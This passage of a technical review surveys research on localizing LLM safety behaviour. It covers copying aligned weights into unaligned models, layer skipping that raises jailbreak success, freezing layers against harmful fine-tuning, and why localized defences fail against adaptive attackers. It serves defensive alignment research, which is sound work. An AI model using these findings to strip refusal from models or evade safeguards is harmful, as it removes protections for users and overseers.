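Li, Yao and colleagues looked for safety layers inside a single aligned model. Zong, Mohanty and Krishnamachari (2026), in *Localizing Safety Alignment*, instead copied weights from aligned models into unaligned ones to see which weights transferred refusal. They paired aligned and unaligned models that shared an architecture: RealSafe-R1-7B with DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B (28 layers each), and a safety-trained Llama with Llama-3.1-8B (32 layers each). From each of three benchmarks, they kept 30 harmful prompts that the aligned model refused and the unaligned model answered.

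In both pairs, copying all the MLP weights transferred far more refusal than copying all the attention weights. Zong and colleagues later repeated the experiment on the first pair with 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts, chosen in the same way.

| Weights copied into the unaligned model | Harmful prompts refused (of 100) | Harmless prompts refused (of 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Attention, all layers | 8 | 2 |
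| MLPs, all layers | 61 | 33 |
| MLPs, layers 8–11 only | 13 | 1 |
| Attention and MLPs, first half of the network | 24 | 4 |
| Attention and MLPs, second half of the network | 44 | 7 |

To locate refusal more precisely, they divided the MLPs into blocks of four layers and added one block at a time, each time choosing the block that increased refusals most. They ran this search for each pair on each of the three benchmarks. In all six searches, the first block chosen was layers 8–11, counting from 0.

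This agreement is less impressive than it sounds. In the Llama pair, layers 8–11 alone produced two refusals out of 30 on one benchmark, one on another and none on the third, where no other block produced any either. In the other pair, five of the seven blocks tied at three refusals on that third benchmark. Zong and colleagues broke ties by counting safe answers that were not refusals, so this secondary measure decided two of the six first places. With 100 prompts, layers 8–11 again came first, but with 13 refusals against 11 for layers 20–23, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

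Comparing the two halves of the network also complicates the claim. In the first pair, the second half transferred more refusal than the first, even though the most effective small block, layers 8–11, is in the first half. In the Llama pair, the first half instead did better on two benchmarks and equally well on the third.

Adding more aligned weights sometimes reduced refusal. On one benchmark, copying six of the first pair's seven MLP blocks produced refusals on 24 of 30 harmful prompts, but copying all seven produced only 19. Refusals fell at some point in five of the six searches. In the larger test, adding the last block lowered the count only from 64 to 61, which could be chance. Still, the repeated falls suggest a block's effect depends on which others are present.

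Copying one layer could produce more refusals than copying its whole block. In the first pair, copying only the MLP of layer 8 produced five refusals on one benchmark, while copying all of layers 8–11 produced three. These counts are too small for the ranking of individual layers to mean much. A layer's score is also hard to interpret when its effect depends on neighbouring layers.

### Late layers and disguised requests

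A different kind of experiment points to layers well after the published band. To save computation, some systems let a language model skip layers for certain tokens. In *SafeDepth*, Li and Harris (2026) tested such systems and found that skipping made models more willing to answer harmful requests. One of the systems, FlexiDepth, can skip only layers 17–32 of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, so it always runs layers 6–12 in full, which are the safety layers Li, Yao and colleagues reported for this model.

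| Set of harmful requests | Unsafe answers, all layers running | Unsafe answers, FlexiDepth |
|---|---|---|
| StrongREJECT | 0.32% | 1.60% |
| HarmBench | 3.77% | 11.95% |
| JailbreakBench Attacks | 4.50% | 41.00% |
| WildJailbreak | 8.33% | 41.67% |
| HarmBench with human-written jailbreaks | 9.00% | 55.44% |

The increase was largest on the last three sets, which contain prompts written to get around refusal. Leaving the published band intact was therefore not enough to preserve the model's behaviour on these prompts. On StrongREJECT, which asks for harmful help more directly, the model still answered safely more than 98% of the time. How much the late layers matter depends on the wording of the request, so a location found with plain requests may not hold for disguised ones.

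FlexiDepth also adds trained components, and these may have caused some of the damage. Li and Harris therefore made the adapted models run layers they would otherwise have skipped. Restoring layers while a model was processing the prompt reduced unsafe answers more consistently than restoring them while it was generating its answer. When they restored one layer at a time, some layers reduced unsafe answers and others increased them. In some cases, a model's activations already showed that a request was harmful, yet running or skipping a single later layer changed whether the answer was safe.

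Li and Harris used this to train SafeDepth, a system that learns which layers to run for each token. For a request that the model answered unsafely, they switched one layer on or off for the whole prompt and regenerated the full answer. If the new answer was safe, they looked for individual tokens where switching that layer was enough. When no single switch worked, they tried combinations and kept each successful one as a group.

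With this training, the model gave unsafe answers on WildJailbreak 30.21% of the time, compared with 46.80% for an otherwise similar version that had learned only to save computation. It also refused fewer harmless requests on the XSTest benchmark, 4.00% compared with 15.20%. Total computation rose by only about 5%, so the improvement came mainly from choosing different layers. The choice of layers therefore affected robustness, but only to altered prompts and in a model that skips layers. Li and Harris kept the model's original weights frozen and did not test how well its refusals would survive fine-tuning.

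### Why the locations differ

Other studies place safety nearer the input. *Panacea* (2025), which perturbs a model's weights after fine-tuning to restore its safety, finds that early and middle layers contribute most in Llama-2-7B. It cites work in which disabling the first ten layers almost completely removed the model's safety behaviour, and takes this as evidence that the middle layers are responsible. But the first ten of 32 layers are mostly early ones, and disabling them also changes the input to every later layer. The result shows that safe behaviour depends on those layers, but most other behaviour probably does too.

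The term "safety layers" also has more than one meaning. In *Defending Large Language Models Against Jailbreak Attacks via Layer-specific Editing*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2024) used it for layers they found by pruning, that is, by removing layers and seeing what changed. The table compares the main claims.

| Study | Method | Model | Layers found | What the study measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
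| Li, Yao and colleagues | Scaling the weights of a band | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 6–12 of 32 | Refusals of harmless questions |
| Li, Su and colleagues | The same, with more sets of questions | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Upper edge at 13, 16 or 28 | Refusals of harmless questions |
| *Panacea* | Perturbing weights after fine-tuning | Llama-2-7B | Early and middle | Contribution to safety |
| Zong and colleagues | Copying MLP weights from an aligned model | Two pairs, with 28 and 32 layers | 8–11 chosen first | Refusals gained by the unaligned model |
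| Li and Harris | Skipping and restoring layers | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Some layers from 17–32 | Unsafe answers to harmful requests |

Much of the disagreement arises because the methods detect different things. In a hypothetical model with three layers, layer 1 already recognises harmful requests before safety training. Safety training changes only layer 2, which turns this recognition into a tendency to refuse. Layer 3 turns that tendency into the words "I cannot".

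A probe on this model would detect harmfulness from layer 1 onward. Copying weights into the base model would identify layer 2, since the other two layers are the same in both models. Skipping any one of the three layers would end refusal, so this method would identify all three. Each result would be correct for its method, but the term "the safety layers" would refer to a different part of the model each time.

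The findings for Llama-3-8B-Instruct fit this picture. The similarity curves suggest that ordinary and harmful requests become distinguishable well before halfway through the layers, and the skipping experiments suggest that later layers still affect how the model uses this distinction. A real model is also more complicated than the imagined one, because safety training can change all the weights and many layers can contribute to both recognition and refusal.

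This explanation does not cover every difference. Li, Su and colleagues used the same kind of measurement on the same models as the original paper, but found different edges when they changed the harmless questions. That variation is a weakness of the scaling method itself.

### Concentration as an explanation of brittleness

Zong and colleagues connect their finding to how easily fine-tuning removes refusal. They argue that if a few layers carry a disproportionate share of the behaviour, updating those layers can change it substantially. They call this a "plausible explanation" of brittleness and suggest that developers try to encode safety more redundantly across the network. Their argument is the "concentrated means fragile" inference from the first section.

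Their experiments did not test this. They counted refusals after copying weights, but did not fine-tune the resulting models or compare how long concentrated and distributed refusals last. Ordinary fine-tuning also does not target a chosen block of layers, so it may remove refusal without changing layers 8–11 much.

The behaviour is also only modestly concentrated, and is spread unevenly over much of the network. In the larger test, copying all seven MLP blocks produced 61 refusals, which would be about nine per block if each contributed equally. The best single block, layers 8–11, produced 13 on its own, about a fifth of the total. It took four blocks to pass 50 refusals.

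Even if refusal were strongly concentrated in a few layers, the effect would depend on how someone tried to remove it. Spreading refusal across layers should help protect it when weights are deleted or overwritten, but in the two-weight model it did not make refusal last longer under training. To test the explanation, researchers would need to compare models that refuse equally firmly at the start but differ in how concentrated their refusal is, and count how many fine-tuning steps it takes to remove refusal from each.

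## Freezing the located layers and training again

*Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* tests whether it matters which layers are frozen. Lee and colleagues trained six models on harmful examples, located the layer where they could restore refusal, froze every layer up to it and repeated the training. For comparison, they also tried freezing the same number of layers at the other end of the network instead.

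Training on a hundred harmful examples removed refusal whichever end of the model was frozen. With only a few examples, the choice of end made a large difference in some models.

### The layer where refusal comes back

The six models had 7 to 14 billion parameters and came from the Llama, OLMo, Qwen and Yi families. Each refused at least 91% of harmful test requests before the harmful training and at most 6% after it.

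To locate the damage, Lee and colleagues ran the original model and the damaged one side by side on the same text. They patched the damaged model at one layer, replacing its activations with the original's for the prompt and every token of the answer, and let its remaining layers continue from there. In Llama-3.1-8B, patching at layer 12 restored at most 5% of refusals, while patching at layer 15 restored 77% to 91%. The recovery point is the first measured layer where patching restores at least half as many refusals as patching at the last layer.

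Two controls suggest that the patch carries information about the request and doesn't just push the model into a stock refusal. Patching in the original model's activations from a harmless prompt left refusal at 10% or less at every layer. Activations from a different harmful prompt restored only about half of the refusals when patched into the middle layers.

The recovery point also depends on how much harmful training the model has had. In Llama-3.1-8B it was at layer 12 after five harmful examples and at about layer 17, on average, after a hundred. In all six models it was later after a hundred examples than after the smallest number that removed refusal. Lee and colleagues used a second way of locating refusal in four undamaged models, which was to find the last layer that adds to the direction associated with refusal. That layer came after the recovery point in two models and before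 it in the other two. The recovery point seems to describe the damage from a given amount of training at least as much as it describes how the original model refuses.

### A hundred harmful examples

The table shows the results of training again with every layer up to the recovery point frozen. Lee and colleagues counted refusals by looking for phrases such as "I cannot", and used a separate classifier, Llama-Guard, to judge whether each answer was unsafe. The ranges cover three training runs.

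| Model | Layers frozen | Refusals left | Unsafe answers, nothing frozen | Unsafe, located layers frozen | Unsafe, same number frozen at the other end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0–17 of 32 | 0–1% | 94–98% | 89–92% | 96–97% |
| Tulu-3-8B | 0–15 of 32 | 0–3% | 89–94% | 53–74% | 89–92% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 0–16 of 32 | 0–2% | 84–94% | 49–72% | 84–88% |
| OLMo-2-13B | 0–20 of 40 | 0–1% | 89–95% | 23–63% | 89–96% |
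| Qwen2.5-14B | 0–31 of 48 | 0% | 92–98% | 65–84% | 77–89% |
| Yi-1.5-9B | 0–39 of 48 | 0–1% | 87–96% | 70–86% | 92–97% |

Explicit refusal was as rare when the located layers were frozen as when no layers were frozen. The first test used adapters, but Lee and colleagues got the same result when they trained the full weights of Llama-3.1-8B.

The share of answers rated unsafe did depend on which layers were frozen. Freezing the located layers lowered it in all six models, while freezing the same number of layers at the other end barely changed it except in Qwen. The drop was only a few percentage points in Llama-3.1-8B with adapters, but it was larger with full training, where 67% to 85% of answers were unsafe instead of 96% to 98%.

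The two measures diverge because many answers from the partly frozen models contained no standard refusal but gave no harmful help either. Such answers made up 30% across the six models, compared with 7% when nothing was frozen. About two thirds of them included a legal or ethical warning. In a typical case, the model repeated the request and added that it was illegal. Whether freezing preserved safety therefore depends partly on whether safety means refusing or withholding harmful help. By the second standard, freezing preserved some safety, but most answers were still unsafe in most of the models.

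### How far the recovery point moved

Lee and colleagues then located the recovery point again in the partly frozen models. For Llama-3.1-8B they tried several boundaries.

| Layers frozen during harmful training | Recovery point in three runs |
|---|---|
| None | 15, 15, 15 |
| 0–5 | 15, 15, 15 |
| 0–11 | 18, 15, 18 |
| 0–17 | 28, 27, 27 |
| 0–23 | 29, 30, 29 or later |
| 0–27 | 30 or later in all three |

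Some of this movement is unavoidable because the frozen layers are identical in the original and damaged models. Patching at those layers changes nothing, so the recovery point has to lie above them. But with layers 0–17 frozen, it could have moved to layer 18, and it moved to layer 27 or 28.

In the other five models, the new recovery point was closer to the boundary. It was two layers above the boundary in Tulu and OLMo-2-7B, two or three in OLMo-2-13B, four in Yi, and four to nine in Qwen. Much of the movement in those models may be unavoidable, so the evidence that damage moves a long way comes mainly from Llama-3.1-8B.

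Even without a large shift in location, the experiment shows why the first location was a poor guide to which layers to defend. When nothing was frozen, training also changed the upper layers of Llama-3.1-8B, but restoring the original activations at layer 15 brought refusal back. The changes above layer 15 were therefore not enough to end refusal on their own. When training could change only the upper layers, it changed them enough to end refusal. As the frozen region grew, the total change to the weights fell to 55% of that in the unrestricted run, but the average change per trainable matrix rose to 157%. Similarly, freezing one weight in the two-weight model makes training push the other further.

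The first recovery point showed which changes had removed refusal in one training run, but not which other changes would also have removed it. Hase and colleagues found a similar limit in causal tracing, which could not show which layers could be edited to change a fact.

### A few harmful examples

Freezing worked much better when the training data contained fewer harmful examples. The next table gives the share of harmful requests that each model still refused.

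| Model | Harmful examples | Nothing frozen | Located layers frozen | Same number frozen at the other end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 5 | 0–5% | 91–96% | 16–24% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 25 | 10–18% | 95–98% | 30–50% |
| Tulu-3-8B | 25 | 1–5% | 21–52% | 1–5% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 25 | 0–2% | 33–60% | 26–35% |
| Yi-1.5-9B | 10 | 5–13% | 85–93% | 80–87% |

In Llama-3.1-8B and OLMo-2-7B, freezing the located layers kept refusal close to its original level, while freezing the same number of layers at the other end did not. The difference was large, and it must come from the position of the frozen layers. Tulu and Qwen kept part of their refusal. In Yi both freezes worked, which suggests that training fewer weights was enough by itself. OLMo-2-13B still refused after five or ten examples with nothing frozen, so those runs could not test the freeze.

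In Llama-3.1-8B, freezing the located layers protected refusal against training on ten harmful examples, but the protection had collapsed by twenty-five. When the training data mixed five harmful examples with 95 ordinary ones, the model with frozen layers refused 74% to 92% of harmful requests, compared with at most 10% with nothing frozen, and still learned the ordinary task. With fifteen harmful examples in the hundred, refusal fell to between 8% and 14%. Lee and colleagues conclude that freezing can help a customer whose data accidentally contain a little harmful material, but does not protect against someone who chooses how much to include.

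The two OLMo models provide more evidence that position matters, this time after training on a hundred harmful examples. OLMo-2-13B still refused 71% to 78% of harmful requests when training could change only its last two layers, but 1% to 3% when it could change only the first two. OLMo-2-7B showed the same pattern with lower refusal rates. The other four models refused 13% of harmful requests or less when training could change only their last two layers.

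These comparisons favour freezing the lower part of a network over the upper part, but they do not show whether freezing the recovery point itself matters. In Llama-3.1-8B, the located freeze covered layers 0–17 and the comparison freeze covered layers 14–31, so both included layer 15. The benefit must have come from freezing layers 0–13 rather than 18–31. A sharper test would use a few harmful examples and compare a freeze that ends just below the recovery point with one that just covers it. If both worked equally well, freezing the early layers would be enough, without locating the behaviour first.

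### The published safety layers under the same test

Lee and colleagues also tested the bands that Li, Yao and colleagues had published as safety layers. In each of the four models for which those bands were reported, they froze only the published band and trained all the other weights on a hundred harmful examples.

| Model | Band frozen | Refusals before | Nothing frozen | Band frozen | Equally wide band frozen higher up |
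|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 6–12 | 98–100% | 0–1% | 0–1% | 0% |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 6–14 | 99–100% | 1–13% | 0–10% | 5–14% |
| Gemma-2B-it | 6–11 | 93–97% | 1–9% | 12–19% | 4–15% |
| Phi-3-mini-4k | 11–15 | 99–100% | 1% | 1–5% | 0–3% |

Freezing the published band noticeably helped only Gemma, and even there, freezing the comparison band worked better in one of the three runs. In Llama-2-7B-Chat, freezing the comparison band preserved slightly more refusal than freezing the published one.

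Li, Yao and colleagues obtained much better results, but they used different training data, so the two sets of results do not contradict each other. According to Lee and colleagues, the original evaluation used ordinary instructions or backdoor data. Training on ordinary instructions weakens refusal as a side effect, without specifically rewarding answers to harmful requests. Harmful question-and-answer pairs reward those answers directly, so training keeps weakening refusal for as long as any is left. Freezing a band of layers could plausibly reduce the side effect but fail to preserve refusal when the model trains on harmful pairs. The type of data may not fully explain the difference, though, since Baek's list of the published tests includes openly harmful data.

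Freezing can work well in a milder test. In *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on ten examples designed to shift its identity as an assistant. With nothing frozen, the model complied with 99.8% of harmful requests. Freezing the bottom three layers reduced this to 79.6%, and freezing the bottom six reduced it to 1.2%.

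Those six layers lie almost entirely below the band of "safety layers" published for the same model, so protecting that band cannot explain the result. The result fits Lee and colleagues' finding that freezing the lower part of the network had an advantage with small amounts of harmful data. But Zheng and colleagues did not freeze six layers elsewhere for comparison, so their test can't separate the effect of position from the effect of training fewer weights. They also say they do not intend the method as a defence against jailbreaks.

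They wanted to show that a model can lose a behaviour without losing what it learned. After the ten examples had removed refusal, they trained the model on ten harmful requests paired with refusals, and its safety score rose from 0% to about 99%. This quick return suggests that most of what refusal requires was still in the network. It also shows that a behaviour with low robustness can be as easy to restore as to remove, since a similarly small amount of training did both.

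### Freezing individual weights

Freezing whole layers also freezes many weights that have little to do with refusal. Researchers have tried freezing only the weights that matter most for safety, and got similar results.

Wei and colleagues ranked the weights of Llama-2-7B-Chat by their importance for safe answers and froze different shares of them during training on harmless instructions. After ten training examples, the model complied with 53% of harmful requests if nothing was frozen and 23% if the top two thirds of the weights were frozen. After a hundred examples, the figures were 94% and 89%. As with freezing layers, the benefit nearly disappeared with more training. Wei and colleagues did not report a comparison with randomly chosen weights, so even the early benefit may come from training only a third of the weights, regardless of which ones.

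One suggestion is that fine-tuning creates an alternative pathway around the frozen weights. Poppi, Yong and colleagues tested this idea on Qwen-2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B in *Towards Understanding the Fragility of Multilingual LLMs against Fine-Tuning Attacks* (2024). They identified the weights whose changes during harmful training contributed most to unsafe answers across several languages. They then froze those weights, repeated the training and looked again for the most important changes.

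The second set of weights did not overlap with the first. This is expected, because the method scores each weight partly by how much it changed, and a frozen weight cannot change. The stronger evidence is that the second set had about the same effect. In Qwen-2-7B, the first set of changes alone made 31.7% of answers to harmful English prompts unsafe, compared with 30.5% for the second. The results were also similar in Italian and Bengali, though somewhat lower for the second set in Chinese and Arabic. The model could lose its refusal through either set, so freezing one left the other available.

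### Are any weight directions specific to safety?

A direction in weight space is a pattern of simultaneous changes to many weights. Even if safety doesn't depend on particular layers or individual weights, it might depend on particular directions. If so, a developer could block movement along them.

Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct*, looked for such directions in five Llama and Qwen models. They subtracted each base model's weights from those of its aligned version and extracted the main directions of the difference. They then fine-tuned the aligned model on either mathematics problems or harmful answers, and kept only the part of the weight change along those directions. If the directions were specific to safety, this part should have produced much of the harm from the harmful training but little of the benefit from the mathematics training.

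Keeping the alignment directions generally gave higher mathematics accuracy and higher harmfulness than keeping an equal number of random directions. In Llama-3.2-1B, keeping a quarter of the directions gave 21% accuracy, compared with 16% to 17% for random choices, and a harmfulness score of 3.29 on a scale from 1 to 5, compared with 3.05 to 3.11. In Llama-2-7B, the same procedure made more difference to harmfulness (2.34, compared with 1.91) than to accuracy (24%, compared with 23%). That model's alignment directions may be somewhat more closely connected to safety than to learning in general.

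Ponkshe and colleagues also compared the main directions of the weight changes from alignment, harmful training and mathematics training. Alignment and harmful training did not have the largest overlap in any layer of any of the five models, though one would expect them to share the most because they push the same behaviour in opposite directions. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, they repeated the first experiment on ten individual layers and found none that separated safety from ordinary learning.

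These findings concern the directions in which weights change most. Directions that account for very little of the change could still have a large effect on refusal. Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, develop a theory in which alignment does depend on a small set of highly sensitive directions. Their argument has three steps:

1. Alignment worsens with the square of the distance, d, that the weights move along the sensitive directions, so the loss is at least about λd², where λ measures the sensitivity.
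2. Harmless training may start out with almost no movement along these directions, but the curvature of its own objective bends its path toward them. The distance d then grows like γt², where t is training time and γ measures the strength of the bending.
3. Substituting the second expression into the first gives a loss that grows like λγ²t⁴.

Under this law, doubling the training time multiplies the damage by sixteen. Refusal could therefore seem stable at first and then fail quickly, even if a check at the start found training moving in a safe direction. The result applies to early training and assumes that the bending occurs. Springer and colleagues also assume, for simplicity, that the model starts perfectly aligned.

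The two papers disagree about whether a small safety-related subspace exists, but they measure different things, so both could be right. They agree that blocking a fixed set of directions chosen before training is unlikely to be enough.

### Recognising harm without refusing

A model can stop refusing harmful requests while its activations still distinguish them from harmless ones. Lee and colleagues trained probes on the six original models and applied them unchanged to the damaged versions. The probes still ranked most harmful prompts above most harmless ones, with scores of 0.750 to 0.995, where 0.5 is chance.

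Base models that never had safety training separate the prompts almost as well, as the first section described, so a probe's success does not show that the safety training survived. At each layer tested, the aligned model scored only 0.026 to 0.043 higher than its base version. A classifier that used only the words in the prompts, with no language model, scored 0.834 to 0.846, so much of the distinction is available from vocabulary. A probe's success therefore shows that harmfulness is readable, but the model may still have no disposition to refuse.

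A probe gives each prompt a score and classifies it as harmful if the score is above a cutoff. The harmful training mostly preserved the order of the scores but shifted them as a whole, so the old cutoff often put nearly every prompt on the same side. In 49 of 72 measurements, accuracy with the old cutoff was 60% or less. Setting a new cutoff from harmless prompts raised average accuracy on new prompts in Llama-3.1-8B from 60% to 71%. The new cutoff might help someone monitor a damaged model, but it doesn't make the model refuse.

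Ponkshe and colleagues found that harmful and harmless prompts produce overlapping patterns of activation. This can be consistent with the results from these probes, because their measure compares the main directions along which each group of prompts varies. Two groups can vary along the same directions and still be slightly offset from each other, and a small, consistent offset is enough for a probe to tell them apart.

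The parts of a model that best detect harm may also not be the ones that produce refusal. Wei and colleagues trained a probe on each attention head of Llama-2-7B-Chat, and more than half of the probes identified harmful instructions with over 95% accuracy. But removing the heads with the best probes damaged safety less than removing weights chosen for their effect on safe answers, when both removals reduced the model's general ability by the same amount.

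Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reasoning-Induced Misalignment via Safety-Direction Penalty*, measured recognition and refusal separately. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5 models with 3 and 7 billion parameters on harmless reasoning problems. The smaller model then fulfilled 20% of harmful requests, up from 10%, and the larger one fulfilled 25%, up from 13%. The accuracy of a probe that predicted whether a request was harmful stayed at 0.98. A second probe, which predicted whether the model would refuse, did no better after fine-tuning than always guessing the more common outcome.

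Zhu and colleagues interpret this as a failure to act on recognised harm. However, the behaviour changed less than the second probe's results, since both models still did not fulfil about three quarters or more of the harmful requests. The trained models often write out their reasoning before they answer, so whether they comply may be determined during that reasoning, too late for a probe on the prompt to detect.

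They also tested whether protecting a located band could prevent the damage. For each model, they found the layers where training changed the activations for harmful prompts the most relative to harmless ones. They then repeated the training with a penalty, applied only in those layers, on movement along the direction that separates refusing from complying. Unlike a freeze, this left the weights free to change.

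In the 7-billion-parameter model, protecting layers 15–19 of 28 was enough to reduce harmful compliance to 11%, slightly below its original level. In the 3-billion-parameter model, protecting layers 20–26 of 36 almost eliminated movement in those layers, but later layers continued to move and safety did not recover. Extending the penalty to layers 19–32 brought harmful compliance back to 10%.

The original damage occurred only in some models. Training on the same reasoning data did not produce weaker safety with intact reasoning in the 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, or in the Gemma and Ministral models that Zhu and colleagues tried.

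### Five checks for a defence based on location

Lee and colleagues propose five checks that a localization should pass before anyone relies on it for a defence. The checks draw partly on a second defence, which repairs a damaged model by removing the largest components of its weight change. The repair restored refusal in four models but failed in Llama-3.1-8B against training designed with it in mind.

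1. *Test it against someone who knows about it.* Both the layer freeze and the repair ended with no refusal under this condition.
2. *Report the range in which it works.* For example, the freeze in Llama-3.1-8B held at five harmful examples and failed well before a hundred.
3. *Measure harmless requests too.* One attempted repair brought refusal of harmful requests back to 98%, but the model then also refused 66% of harmless ones.
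4. *Compare it with a matched control.* A method that projected the weight change onto alignment directions seemed to repair refusal after two kinds of adaptive training. Simply shrinking the weight change by the same amount worked equally well.
5. *Give the defender a way to detect failure.* A detector based on the shape of the weight change caught only 3 of 14 failed repairs in Llama-3.1-8B.

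## Removing layers and components: robustness from backup computation

Deleting a layer tests how much the model's behaviour depends on it, whereas freezing a layer protects its weights from training. On some tests, deleting a model's late layers does very little damage. We would expect great damage if the behaviours that are hardest to change were in those layers.

### Deleting up to half of the layers

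Gromov, Tirumala and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers*, deleted blocks of consecutive layers from models with 2.7 to 70 billion parameters. After a deletion, the vector that would have entered the block goes straight to the next layer, which then receives an input unlike those it received in training, unless the deleted block changed the vector very little. They therefore measured the angle between the vectors entering and leaving each possible block, and deleted the block with the smallest angle. It usually consisted of late layers but did not include the last one. The last layer changes the vector a great deal, and they advise never removing it.

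They also tried "healing" the shortened models with a small amount of further training on ordinary web text. As they removed more layers, accuracy on the MMLU exam stayed nearly flat and then dropped suddenly to 25%, the score for guessing.

| Models | Share of layers removed when MMLU accuracy fell to chance |
|---|---|
| Llama-2 family | 45–55% |
| Mistral-7B | 35% |
| Phi-2 | 25% |
| Qwen family | 20% |

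BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions about short passages, gave similar results. But in Llama-2-70B, scores on GSM8K (school mathematics problems) and HellaSwag (choosing the most sensible continuation of a text) fell as soon as any layers were removed. The error in predicting ordinary text also rose steadily as more layers were removed, even after healing. Gromov and colleagues conclude that late layers matter less for stored knowledge than for reasoning.

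Multiple-choice exams are a lenient test because the model only has to rank the right letter first. Its answer often settles well before the last layer, which may be why it can lose so many late layers without changing its choice.

The results also depend on healing. Gromov and colleagues tried a simpler method that measured no angles and deleted layers from the end of the model, starting just before the last one. Accuracy quickly fell to near chance, but after healing it nearly matched that of the more careful method. With the simpler method, the model could therefore do without its late layers on these questions only after the remaining layers had adapted.

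### Which layers a model can lose

Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024), in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, deleted one layer at a time from GPT-2 and Pythia models, or swapped two neighbouring layers, without retraining. The models generally kept 72% to 95% of their original prediction accuracy. Without the first layer, however, the models spread their predictions too widely over the vocabulary to be useful. Swapping the last two layers was similarly destructive in Pythia but did little harm in GPT-2.

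Swapping two neighbouring layers in the middle of the network did less damage than deleting one layer. This seems to be an exception to Hase and colleagues' observation that reordering layers usually does great damage.

Csordás and colleagues tested what late layers contribute by skipping individual layers of Llama 3.1 70B. Skipping a layer in the second half of the model barely changed what the layers after it computed. It also barely changed predictions for later tokens, except with certain layers near the very top. But it affected the prediction of the current token about as much as skipping an earlier layer did. Late layers therefore seem to refine the current prediction largely independently of one another. Most of these measurements used only ten mathematics problems.

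More recent work confirms that no one group of layers is always dispensable. *Demystifying the Roles of LLM Layers in Retrieval, Knowledge, and Reasoning* (2025) finds that early layers matter most for retrieval and for the probabilities a model assigns to text, while middle and late layers are essential for reasoning and for writing answers, though the pattern varied with the task, the metric and the model. *Skip a Layer or Loop it?* (2025) chooses which layers to run for each input. Its choices consistently kept the early layers and skipped middle layers more often, but in larger models the skipping spread over both middle and late layers. *SimDiff* (2026) chooses which layers to delete using both similarity and how much each layer transforms the vector, and keeps over 91% of Llama-2-7B's performance after deleting a quarter of its layers.

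Early layers usually affect later computation more than late layers do, though not in every model. *From Words to Amino Acids* (2026) repeated the skipping experiments on models trained on protein sequences. Skipping late layers generally had little effect on later computation, but in ESM3, skipping the earliest layers had the weakest effects.

These results count against the inference that a behaviour is hard to change because it arises in late layers. That inference relied on late layers working on the output of all the earlier ones, but this dependence makes a late behaviour more vulnerable to deletion, since removing either its own layer or an earlier one can break it. The results also count against the opposite inference, that late behaviours are superficial, because some abilities deteriorate as soon as late layers are removed.

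None of these deletion studies measured refusal. The closest evidence is the layer-skipping experiment by Li and Harris, where the damage was greatest for disguised requests.

### Direct effect and total effect

A model can also lose a component that was contributing to its answer and still give that answer, because later components change what they do. Researchers call this self-repair. They detect it by comparing two measures of a component's importance:

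- The direct effect is what the component's own output adds to the score of a token, with every other component's output held constant.
- The total effect is how much the score changes when the experimenter ablates the component and lets all the later ones respond.

In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found that the total effect was smaller than the direct effect for most layers and prompts. One would expect it to be at least as large, since ablation can also disrupt the components that use the missing output. The researchers used a 32-layer model with 7 billion parameters and 1,209 prompts about facts. They ablated a layer's attention output by replacing it with the output from a different prompt.

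In one example, ablating the attention output at layer 18 increased the contribution of layer 20's attention output to the answer. Late MLPs, which partly cancelled the leading answer in the intact model, cancelled less of it after the ablation. These two responses were strongest in the middle layers, where together they restored about 70% of the lost score.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, extended this to single attention heads and to ordinary text. They define:

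self-repair = change in the token's score − change in the head's direct effect

Suppose a head adds 0.5 to the score of the correct token. If ablating it lowers that score by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3, so the rest of the model has made up for 60% of the loss.

Self-repair has been found in several model families, but it is incomplete and irregular. When the same head is removed, the rest of the model can make up for almost none of the lost effect on one token and more than all of it on another, so that removing the head improves the prediction. A fixed correction, such as adding back 70%, therefore can't recover a component's importance from its ablation score.

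### A spare part, or less cancelling

The formula does not distinguish between a backup that takes over and a later component that stops cancelling. The table shows an invented case of each. In the first, component B does nothing until A is removed. In the second, N cancels 70% of whatever A writes. Rushing and Nanda also describe this kind of cancelling.

| | A with a backup, B | A with a canceller, N |
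|---|---|---|
| Contributions in the intact model | A = 1, B = 0 | A = 1, N = −0.7 |
| Sum in the intact model | 1 | 0.3 |
| Sum without A | 0.7 (B takes over) | 0 (nothing to cancel) |
| Fall in the score | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Fall if both components are missing | 1 | 0.3 |

In both cases, A has a direct effect of 1, a total effect of 0.3 and self-repair of 0.7, but only the first model has a backup. In that model, ablation understates what A normally does, because B makes up most of the loss. In the second model, A's net contribution is only 0.3 even before ablation, so the direct effect overstates its role. Removing both A and B distinguishes the two cases.

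Cancelling is common in models that are running normally. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, compared the vectors that neighbouring layers add to the residual stream. In five of seven model families, including Llama 3 and Gemma, each layer's vector tended to point partly in the opposite direction to the previous layer's, with an average cosine similarity of about −0.2. Layers further apart did not show this pattern. When they changed the strength of one layer's contribution, the next layer's correction changed to match. Deleting a layer should therefore also remove some of the correction that would have followed it, which could account for part of the apparent repair.

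Another part comes from the rescaling step before the unembedding, which divides the residual stream by a number proportional to its length. Removing a head usually makes the vector shorter, so the model divides by a smaller number and every remaining contribution grows. Rushing and Nanda write the result as:

change in score = (r − 1) × original score + r × change in direct effect

Here r is the divisor before the ablation divided by the divisor after it. With an original score of 10, a lost direct effect of 0.5 and r = 1.02, the score changes by 0.2 − 0.51 = −0.31. Rescaling alone has made up for 0.19 of the lost 0.5, although no component has taken over the head's function. Rushing and Nanda estimate that rescaling makes up for around 30% of a head's direct effect on average, but they treat the figure as a rough indication.

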